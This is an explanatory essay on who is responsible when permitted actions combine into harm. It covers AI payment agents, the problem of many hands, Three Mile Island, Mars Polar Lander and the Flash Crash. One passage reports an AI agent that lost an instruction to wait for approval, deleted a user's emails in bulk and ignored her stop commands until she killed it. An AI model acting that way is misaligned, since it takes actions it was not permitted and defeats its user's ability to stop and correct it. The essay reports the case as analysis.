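# Who is responsible when an agent causes harm while staying within every documented limit

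## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

We mostly control people, firms and programs by limiting single actions, with rules such as a spending cap, a trading rule or a step in a safety procedure. An agent (any person, firm or program that chooses actions) can stay within every limit and still help cause a serious loss, because the loss comes from many actions together. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether responsibility for such a loss should fall on whoever acted, whoever wrote the limits, whoever ran the system in which the actions combined, or nobody. AI agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as a browser or a payment system, make the question more important because one can take hundreds of steps before a person checks them.

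Suppose the only documented limit on a company's payment agent, meaning the only written bound on what it may do, is that no payment may exceed $1,000. Over a weekend, a fraudster sends the agent 400 forged invoices for $1,000 each. It pays them all, and the company loses $400,000. Each payment is a permitted action, meaning that it breaks no documented limit when checked by itself. Whoever set the limit had presumably decided that the company could survive a $1,000 mistake, but nobody had decided that it could survive 400 of them. An aggregate limit, which bounds the total effect of many actions, would have reduced the loss. With a limit of $20,000 a day, the agent would have stopped after 20 payments each day, and the company would have lost $40,000 over the weekend.

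### Accumulation and interaction

The $400,000 loss is harm from accumulation. One agent takes many steps, and the total is simply their sum.

Harm from interaction requires several agents and something they share. Suppose 400 firms each keep $1,000 in a fund, which holds $250,000 in cash and has lent out the other $150,000. Each firm has its own agent, which may withdraw the firm's money if the fund's cash falls below a level the firm has chosen. One withdrawal hurts nobody, but it lowers the cash, which sets off a second agent, whose withdrawal sets off a third. After 250 withdrawals the fund is empty and 150 firms cannot get their money. Both this loss and the $400,000 are combined harm, meaning that several permitted actions produced it together and no single one would have. If trouble spreads between the agents faster than anyone can step in, the system has tight coupling, which is one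 of the two parts of the sociologist Charles Perrow's explanation of "normal accidents".

Checking each action separately cannot establish that all of them together are safe. If h(a) is the harm that action a does alone and H is the harm that all n actions do together, then in accumulation H = h(a₁) + … + h(aₙ). A check that keeps every h(a) at or below a limit L ensures that H is at most n × L, but that can still be a large harm unless n is also limited. In the fund, every h(a) is zero and so is their sum, while H is 150 firms without their money. A stricter check on single withdrawals would not prevent this unless it forbade them, because the harm it measures is already zero for each one.

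Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes the same mismatch in how people supervise AI agents. A user approves a task and the software asks for confirmation of individual operations, but nobody approves the outcome those operations produce. A log might contain forty-seven approvals and no information about what the approved steps lead to.

The two kinds of harm also differ in who could have noticed them. All 400 payments are in one company's ledger, and anybody there could have added them up. Each depositor's records show a single withdrawal, and only the fund has a record of them all. On the open internet there may be no such fund, and so nobody with the full list. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian government paid for, sorts deployments of AI agents on roughly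 this basis: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations work under agreed rules, or the agents meet where no central authority exists. From the first category to the third, the organisation that deployed the agent is less and less able to apply the useful controls itself.

### Broken limits, bad limits and limits that do not add up

"The rules failed" is a common verdict after a loss, and it can mean any of three things.

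Some harm that seems to occur within every documented limit may actually involve a broken one. Huang recounts how a researcher at Meta told an AI agent to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued despite her stop commands until she killed the process. Her written instruction was a documented limit, and the agent broke it, so this is not a case of harm caused by a compliant agent, although Huang groups it with failures that build up from individually acceptable operations.

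Someone may also have written a limit badly. If a clerk types the payment cap as $400,000 instead of $1,000, one permitted payment can do all the damage. A workable test is whether a single permitted action would have been enough to cause the harm. If so, the fault is in how the limit was written, and a better number fixes it.

In the remaining case, each limit is sound for one actor but unsound for all of them together. Letting a depositor withdraw its own $1,000 is clearly reasonable. Lowering the limit helps only for a while. If each firm can withdraw at most $600, 400 firms can take out only $240,000, which the fund has. If another 100 firms join and the fund lends out whatever they deposit, the possible withdrawals rise to $300,000. The fund is then in danger again, even though nobody has changed or broken a limit.

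The payment agent partly fits each of the last two descriptions. Its $1,000 cap was sensible for a single payment, but there was no daily cap to go with it. Since the company wrote all the limits and owned the ledger, it seems fair to call that omission bad drafting. No single party set the limits for all 400 depositors, so nobody can be blamed in the same way, unless setting them was the fund's job.

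### What "responsible" means

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*, to separate the senses of "responsible". The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning that it was his job. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. A rumour that he was insane raises the question of whether he had the capacity to be responsible for anything.

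Four senses of responsibility matter for combined harm. Role responsibility is the set of duties that comes with a position. Causal responsibility means only that an agent's action contributed to the result. Legal responsibility means that the law makes a party pay or punishes it. Moral responsibility for a bad result means deserving blame for it. In the payment example, the agent and the fraudster both caused the loss. The treasurer, say, had a duty to watch the account. The law might put the cost on the company, the bank or the software's maker. These facts don't settle whether anyone apart from the fraudster deserves blame.

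Legal responsibility often differs from moral responsibility, so knowing who paid for a harm is weak evidence of who was at fault. Under strict liability, a court can make a party pay without proof of fault. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, add that a society may pick someone to answer for a harm because that party has the money to pay, holds high office, or is the only one able to explain what happened.

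### When is blame fair?

Philosophers argue about the details, but most accounts of blame need some version of three conditions.

- Control: the person's action made a difference to the event, and they were free to act otherwise.
- Knowledge: they knew that harm might follow, or should have known.
- Fault: they did something wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's version is that the act made harm unduly likely, through intent or negligence, and that the harm which followed was of the kind the act made likely.

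The first two appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). An earlier entry in the encyclopedia with the same title sets out Feinberg's analysis of the third.

When every step was permitted, fault is the condition for responsibility that fails. A limit sets in advance how much risk is acceptable, so an agent that stayed inside it can be defended on the ground that it followed the rules, which lawyers call the compliance defence. This is a good defence for each single payment, but it doesn't protect a treasurer who left the agent running all weekend with no daily cap and no one watching. That omission is a separate, earlier act, and it can be negligent even though all 400 payments were within the limits.

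In the fund case, the other two conditions are also weaker. No firm knew the levels at which the others would withdraw. The firms also had almost no control over the outcome, since if one late in the chain had not withdrawn, the only difference would have been who lost money.

A case in *Being implicated*, a paper on when guilt and indignation over outcomes are fitting, suggests that one careless participant cannot take the blame for everything. A large group of people pour a boat-paint solvent into a lake because a normally reliable source has wrongly told them it is harmless. Together they pour in enough to kill the fish many times over. Adam also pours in a little, knowing that it is toxic. His share would have been harmless alone and made no difference to the outcome. *Being implicated* argues that indignation at Adam's recklessness is fitting, but that indignation at him over the dead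 fish would be fitting only if the others were at fault too. If this is right, finding one guilty party among many compliant ones does not make that party responsible for the whole loss. Several proposed formulas calculate how large that party's share should be.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson named the general difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. He wanted to ask what each individual had caused and how far they had acted voluntarily.

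Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate her argument that many people contribute to a system at several levels: no one in a company makes every development decision, different groups of engineers write different modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault instead of the code. The person who causes the harm can then be different from the person at fault, as when a user presses a button and triggers a designer's error.

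The usual example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents and found it hard to blame any single person, because each person's contribution might not have been fatal without the others. But many of those contributions were ordinary failings, such as software errors and inadequate testing. When many people are involved, their permitted actions can combine to cause harm, but one person's negligence can also be hard to see, so an investigator has to find out which happened.

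In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors use the term more strictly, only for situations in which it is reasonable to hold the group responsible but unreasonable to hold any of its members responsible. They call a crowd like the 400 depositors an occasional collection, meaning a set of agents who have no common aim but could still reasonably be expected to organise to prevent a harm. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that responsibility goes missing.

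Thompson came to think that individual responsibility covers more than people suppose, though not everything. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) recommends describing the failure narrowly. An investigator who can't find anyone who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill may still be able to name who skipped the usual precautions on the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because a competent official should expect certain common patterns of fault even without foreseeing the particular one. Thompson concedes that a disaster can still be larger than the sum of what individuals did wrong. He proposes appointing named overseers to monitor the structure and change it, so that it is clear whom to blame next time. For the payment agent, that means giving someone the job of watching the total.

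### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This is fair because the operator can learn from the operating manual what the machine will do, and so gains control of it.

A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can cause harm that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that has altered its own settings to suit the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The wait was not a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Nobody had enough control over the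 lift to deserve blame, and this absence is called the responsibility gap. Matthias notes that societies already live with losses that are nobody's fault and spread the cost through taxes and insurance, but he was alarmed that this class of losses would keep growing.

His gap depends on learning and unpredictability, but the payment agent's case requires neither. A ten-line script with a $1,000 cap would have paid the same 400 invoices. When several parts combine to cause harm, there may be no one to blame, even if each part is simple and works exactly as documented.

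The main reply is that such gaps are rare, because somebody chose to deploy the system. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and hold that there are none. They argue partly that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that there can be a reason to do only what is possible, so blame cannot be both fitting and impossible to assign. A company that has lost $400,000 learns little from this argument, but their diagnosis of apparent gaps is more useful. Sometimes the event was an accident and no blame was due. In other cases blame falls indirectly, as it does on a drunk driver who could not control the car but could have chosen not to drive. In their example, the operators of an industrial plant oversee compliance with its safety standards, but the safety officers and managers have failed to put crucial measures in place. When a machine fails and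 injures a worker, the operators have an excuse, and the officers and managers are to blame. For automated systems, they would look to designers, manufacturers and regulators in the same way.

Matthias half-concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning.

The reply works well for accumulation, because one company switched on the payment agent, chose its limits and could read the ledger. It is much weaker for interaction. Tracing the fund's collapse back to deployment leads to 400 separate decisions, each sensible given what the firm knew, so the problem of many hands returns. Unless whoever ran the fund should have seen the danger, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to call the collapse an accident. That may be the right answer, but the 150 firms would still be unpaid.

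Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe another kind of possible exception in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. Someone deployed the agent, but that person can no longer answer for the harm or pay for it. They model a remedy on maritime law, under which a court can arrest and sell a ship when its owners are out of reach.

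### Five questions for any case

Deciding who should answer for a particular loss takes a handful of facts, and accounts of accidents often leave some of them out.

1. Which documented limits existed, and did any of them bound a total?
2. Did anyone break one? If so, ordinary blame may be enough, and the case says less about compliance than it first seems to.
3. Who could see the total while it was still growing?
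4. Who could have changed it, by stopping the actions, rewriting the limits or redesigning the shared system? Someone who saw the danger and had no power over it is in a different position from someone who had the power and never looked.
5. Who paid in the end, and was it anyone who had a say in the limits?

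## Three Mile Island and Mars Polar Lander: accidents with and without a failed part

The best-known theory of how small events combine into disasters grew out of an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps in the non-nuclear part of the plant stopped. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, Kemeny (1979), the mathematician who led the presidential commission on the accident, called the initial event unimportant in itself. Within hours, part of the reactor core had melted.

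### How the reactor lost its cooling water

The pumps fed the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. When the pumps stopped, the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, so the pressure in its cooling system rose and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the control room's instruments indicated that the valve was closed. The light on the panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, and nothing on the panel showed its actual position.

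No instrument measured the water around the core, because in normal operation the reactor vessel was always full. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls pressure by keeping a cushion of steam above the water. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. Water moved towards the leak, so the level in the tank rose while the core was losing water.

Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators had been strongly warned in training not to let the pressurizer fill up, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. So they turned off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, they turned those off too, and the core overheated. More than two hours passed before a newly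 arrived supervisor suspected the relief valve and had a backup valve closed.

The accident did little physical harm to anyone outside the plant. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. But the reactor never ran again, and the clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The owner shared that cost with its customers, insurers, other utilities, and the state and federal governments. It sued the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, for $4 billion and settled for $37 million in discounts.

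Staff at Three Mile Island did not fully comply with the plant's rules. They had left two valves closed on the backup water supply to the steam generators, which the plant's licence did not allow. An operator found them after eight minutes, and Kemeny's commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome. The staff's response to a hot pipe mattered more. A plant procedure required operators to close the backup valve if the pipe below the relief valve went above 130°F. A valve had been leaking for months, so the pipe was always hotter than that, and the staff had got used to it. When it became hotter still on the morning of the accident, they put it down to the same leak.

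But cutting the emergency cooling, which did most of the damage, was what the operators' training had prepared them to do.

### Perrow's theory

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents like this no matter how well people run them. He classified systems along two dimensions.

Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see directly. An assembly line has little of it, because a breakdown affects the next station and everyone can see where the trouble is. At Three Mile Island, a leak at the top of one tank made the whole system look too full.

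Coupling describes how much slack a system has. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, reorder the work or find a substitute. In a tightly coupled one, such as the US stock market during the Flash Crash of 2010, they don't have time to do so. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because operators don't have the time they need to work out what is happening.

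The organisation that runs such a system also has to meet conflicting needs. Its operators need drilled responses they can carry out at once because the system is tightly coupled, but they also need the freedom to stop and think because it is complex. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their drills in a situation that nobody had drilled for, and their response was wrong.

Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is one more part that can fail or interact with the rest. Perrow's example was the Fermi reactor near Detroit. Its builders added metal plates late in construction as a safety measure, and in 1966 one came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. Backups can also make people less careful or lead managers to run a plant harder. At Three Mile Island, the part that stuck was a safety device. But the containment building, also a safety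 device, kept nearly all the radioactivity inside, so it doesn't follow that such devices do more harm than good.

Perrow's theory only partly covers harm that arises while everyone stays within the limits. He defined a normal accident as an unexpected interaction of several failures, even if those failures are trivial. In the example of the fund with 400 depositors, nothing fails, and every agent does what its owner wanted. Perrow's analysis of coupling still applies there, but his account of how the trouble starts does not, because it requires failures.

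### Was the accident really unavoidable?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, thinks that Perrow's theory explains very few accidents and that its terms are too loose to test. Without a way to measure complexity or coupling, anyone can call a system complex after it has had an accident. Perrow admitted in the book that he had placed systems on his chart by his own judgement because no reliable measure existed. Frederick Wolf (2001) later built a measure of complexity for oil refineries and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases. His measure makes the theory testable for refineries, but his finding doesn't show that accidents are inevitable in any of them.

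In *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), Hopkins also disputes Perrow's main example. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the operators had also cut the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. Hopkins considers this lapse an ordinary management failure of the kind that precedes many disasters.

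Perrow accepted that the management had been poor, but argued that poor management is to be expected and didn't cause the accident. His argument has some merit, because large organisations are full of warnings and most of them come to nothing. But it is weak in this case, because nearly the same accident had happened at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier, and one letter to the plants about it might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

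If Perrow is right, responsibility for the loss lies mainly with those who chose to build such a system, but if Hopkins is right, it lies with the managers who had the warning and didn't pass it on. Hopkins points out that both explanations take blame away from the operators.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, also challenged Perrow. They studied air traffic control, a large electric utility and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, all of which had far fewer accidents than the nature of their work would suggest. On a carrier, decisions normally follow rank, but when the flight deck is busy they pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. If they were right, an organisation can drill its people's responses and still leave them free to think, which Perrow had considered nearly impossible.

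Scott Sagan tested the two views against the record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but he found so many close calls that he judged Perrow's theory the better guide. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who co-wrote the Therac-25 analysis, and her colleagues later objected that the Berkeley group's organisations were not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. An aircraft carrier can send a plane round again, but a reactor core keeps producing heat while the staff work out what is wrong. So the Berkeley research gives good reasons to let junior people stop the work, but it helps less where stopping isn't possible.

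### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost without any part failing. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project. On 3 December 1999 it turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, went silent as planned, and was never heard from again. It sent no data during the descent, so investigators reconstructed what happened from designs and tests. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the software probably shut down the descent engines too early. The review board had little doubt, although it could not rule out other causes.

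Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from one leg was enough to shut them down. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. It was not supposed to act on these readings until the radar showed that the lander had descended to 40 metres.

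The fatal sequence, as JPL reconstructs it, had four steps.

1. At about 1,500 metres the legs unfolded, and the jolt made at least one sensor signal contact for a few hundredths of a second.
2. The software stored "touchdown" for that leg and never erased it.
3. At 40 metres the software checked for faulty sensors by rejecting any that showed contact. The jolt was long over, so the sensor correctly showed no contact and passed.
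4. The software now had a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, and it cut the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour.

Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a chamber at Martian temperatures. The false signals lasted between 7 and 27 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings, and each test included at least one that long. Adding one line of code that reset the stored value fixed the problem.

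The Mars Polar Lander's programmers complied with the software specification they had, but their software arguably violated the requirements for the whole spacecraft. The common claim that the software did exactly what its requirements said is therefore true only of the specification. The spacecraft requirements stated that use of the sensor data "shall not begin" until the lander was near the surface. The software specification repeated the requirements around that sentence but omitted it. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), a separate panel, found that no software requirement called for clearing false signals.

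Even including the missing sentence might not have saved the lander. It did not mention false signals, and a programmer could have thought it was enough to wait until 40 metres before acting on a stored value. The trouble also depended on another requirement, that the software start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This was a precaution, because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused problems on earlier missions. Without it, the software need not have been reading the sensors when the legs unfolded. Perrow's point about safety measures therefore applies here too, although no part failed.

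The project had several chances to notice the flaw. A leg test in June 1997 produced the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998, a test unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error blocked the sensor signals. Technicians corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test. The other software tests could not catch the flaw because they were meant to check the software against its specification. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software satisfied them. The flaw came to light after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines shut down anyway.

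### Accidents as a loss of control

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson uses Mars Polar Lander to argue that investigators should stop looking for the part that broke. She treats safety as a control problem. Every system needs constraints on how its parts behave together, and an accident happens when nobody enforces one of them. For the lander, that constraint was that the engines must not stop before touchdown.

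In her account, a controller, whether a person or a program, works from a model of the thing it controls. If the model is wrong, a sensible action can be harmful. The operators at Three Mile Island thought the relief valve was closed and the system had too much water. The lander's software had a stored value that meant "on the ground" while the lander was still 40 metres up. In both cases the action would have been right if the model had been right.

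In Leveson's method, investigators write down the constraint that nobody enforced, then map who controlled whom, from the equipment up to the managers and regulators. At each level they ask what that person or program was supposed to prevent, what information it had, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. For the lander, these questions soon shift attention away from the programmers, who didn't know about the false signals. The mechanical engineers did, but JPL thinks they may not have known how the software would use the signals. It was the systems engineers' job to connect the two.

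The map also includes higher-level decisions about budget and management. NASA wanted the lander for about half of what its previous Mars lander had cost. To stay within budget, JPL used a small team and relied heavily on Lockheed Martin, so JPL's own line managers saw almost none of the work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, an outside panel estimated that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%.

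One could object to Leveson much as Hopkins objected to Perrow. After any accident, one can name a constraint that would have prevented it, so "inadequate control" is true of every accident and no evidence could count against it. The best reply is that Leveson offers a method of investigation, which should be judged by whether it finds dangers in advance. But finding a danger is not enough. The experts who reviewed the lander before its arrival named the right danger using an older method, then accepted a description of the software in place of a test.

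### Who took the blame

The operators at Three Mile Island were easy to blame. *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, a news item from the American Institute of Physics, reported the commission's conclusion that people, not equipment, were the main cause. The commission meant managers, trainers and regulators as well as operators. But it found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, and Babcock & Wilcox cited the operators' mistakes in its defense when the plant's owner sued.

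Under the usual conditions for blame, the operators have a fairly good defence. They controlled the pumps, but the instruments misled them about the water, and their training supported what they did. The defence is strongest for the first few minutes and weakens over the next two hours, as the pressure stayed low and the pipe stayed hot. Even then, more than 100 alarms had gone off at the start, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones.

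The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish discusses the accident in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. This is almost the reverse of the responsibility gap, since the wrong person is blamed rather than no one. An operator who ignores a clear warning is still to blame, even if the machine was also badly designed.

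Mars Polar Lander is a useful comparison because it had no operator to blame. Nobody on Earth was in contact with it during the descent, so the investigators went directly to the requirements, the tests, the staffing and the budget. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that a person at the controls can draw attention away from earlier decisions that mattered just as much.

If somebody designed a system, it is usually too soon to conclude that nobody is to blame because "the system did it". At Three Mile Island, an engineer chose a light that showed the signal to the valve instead of the valve's position. On the lander, false sensor signals were a familiar problem, and the sentence that went missing was there partly to guard against them. Thompson argues that competent officials should expect common patterns of fault, and this seems to apply to engineers as well.

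But designers have excuses too. The lander's designers had too little money and did not set the budget. No designer can foresee every interaction, and if Perrow is right about the most complex systems, the people who decided to build them should answer for their accidents. Blaming the system excuses designers only if no one could reasonably have checked for the dangerous interaction. On the lander, repeating one test after fixing the wiring might have revealed it.

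## The 2010 Flash Crash: a legitimate sale that helped empty a market

Unlike Mars Polar Lander, the US stock market was never designed as a whole. Each exchange writes its own rules, and thousands of firms run trading programs that react to one another within fractions of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund company began a large sale that broke no rule anyone has identified. In the Flash Crash, which began minutes later, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes, then regained nearly all of them within a quarter of an hour.

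The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. They released their final findings on 30 September as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### From one sale to a market without buyers

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on CME Group's electronic platform in Chicago. One contract was worth a little over $50,000. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in the market, because the profit on the contracts would offset the loss on the shares.

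Prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge of this kind. The official report did not name the company, but Reuters identified it from CME documents as Waddell & Reed in *Single U.S. trade helped spark May's flash crash* (2010). The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the investigators' description quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017).

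At first the market absorbed the sales. High-frequency traders, who buy and sell rapidly and hold little, bought some of the contracts, and so did longer-term investors. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheaper E-minis and sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500. This eased the selling pressure on the E-mini but spread it to the stock market.

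By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' waiting orders in the E-mini market had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of automatic orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points (the index was then above 1,000). After the pause the price steadied and began to rise.

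Many individual stocks kept falling. Investors often leave a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if a share drops to a chosen price, and the fall triggered many of these when hardly anyone was buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. The SEC's chairman testified a few days later that Procter & Gamble had dropped about 37%, and that more than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds had briefly lost over half their value. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

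### Why the selling sped up

The program sold faster as trading volume rose, presumably on the theory that a busy market can absorb more. But volume includes every trade, even those between traders who don't intend to keep what they buy.

Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute. The program sells 1,800 in the next, and high-frequency traders buy them and trade them among themselves. A contract that changes hands ten times adds ten to the volume, although the seller has sold only one. If this trading raises the volume to 60,000 a minute, the program sells 5,400 in the next minute, although no new buyer has arrived. The high-frequency traders then have more contracts to trade among themselves, which can raise the volume again.

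Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, made by more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, these 16 did about a third of all trading, when about 2.4 million contracts changed hands each day. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Even including a larger group of slower intermediaries, the total never went above 6,000. A program selling 5,400 contracts a minute would use up that capacity in just over a minute.

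The official investigators found contracts circulating in this way. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

The program did speed up. It averaged about 2,700 contracts a minute until 2:45, and since CME says the whole sale took about twenty minutes, it must have sold the remaining 40,000 at well over 5,000 a minute. But buyers had returned by then and prices were rising, so its fastest selling did no visible damage. A high rate of selling was dangerous only while buyers were away, and the program could not detect their absence because it took no account of the price.

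According to the official report, Waddell & Reed had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using a slower mix of manual orders and several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, an average of fewer than 250 a minute.

### How much of the crash did the sale cause?

CME Group, which had an interest in defending its market and one of its customers, replied to the official report the day after it came out. It called the orders "legitimate and consistent with market practices" and pointed out that they made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

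CME was probably right that the orders were legitimate, but its percentages prove less than they seem to. A program that follows the previous minute's volume will always lag when volume is climbing. In the illustrative example, it sells 1,800 contracts in the minute when volume reaches 60,000, or only 3% of the total. A share of total volume is also a poor measure of pressure on the price if much of that volume comes from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the minutes before the crash, sellers who weren't just seeking a quick profit sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 by 2:45, so it could account for the whole difference.

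Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed instead of the seller, had not suddenly changed their behaviour. Second by second, the relation between these traders' holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. They normally sold into a falling price, but on other days this did no great harm because no program was selling 75,000 contracts.

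This finding is good evidence that fast traders didn't change their strategy, but the data cover only completed trades, so they can't show whether those traders withdrew offers to buy before anyone accepted them. The official account of the E-mini also drew on an early version of the same research, so the two are not independent.

Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) puts more weight on the connections between markets. Normally, if E-minis become cheap in Chicago, arbitrageurs buy them and sell the equivalent in New York, so a seller in one place can reach buyers in both. In an article for INSEAD's magazine, Menkveld and Yueshen describe how prices in different venues diverged just before the crash. The stocks for which this happened first were also the first to crash. When prices diverge, a large seller has to rely on local buyers, which can be extremely costly.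 Their evidence, which they call suggestive, fits the official account if arbitrageurs carried the selling into the stock market for some minutes and then stopped.

Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only offered contracts and waited for buyers, which would make it harder to accuse the seller of pushing the price down. Using trading data from Waddell & Reed, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available.

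In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined all the orders in the market, including those that never led to a trade. They concluded that an unsettled market and a large sale made in a disruptive way were enough to explain the crash. In their simulation, a crash is more likely when there are many fast traders relative to ordinary investors. Researchers now run the same general kind of simulation with AI traders.

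They were less sure about what ended the crash. As prices fell, reports of trades in SPY reached the market later and later. When the delay got to 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. CME's five-second pause came at almost the same moment. Either or both might have brought the buyers back.

We can't know whether the market would have crashed without the sale. But it had absorbed a sale of the same size when Waddell & Reed made it slowly, and fast traders had followed the same strategies all week without a crash. The loss therefore looks like combined harm, to which the sale contributed substantially. CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, which is hard to reconcile with the official report's account that the sale of futures set off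 the fall.

### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, did break the law that day. He was spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would see supply or demand that wasn't there. In April 2015 the US government accused him of contributing to the crash.

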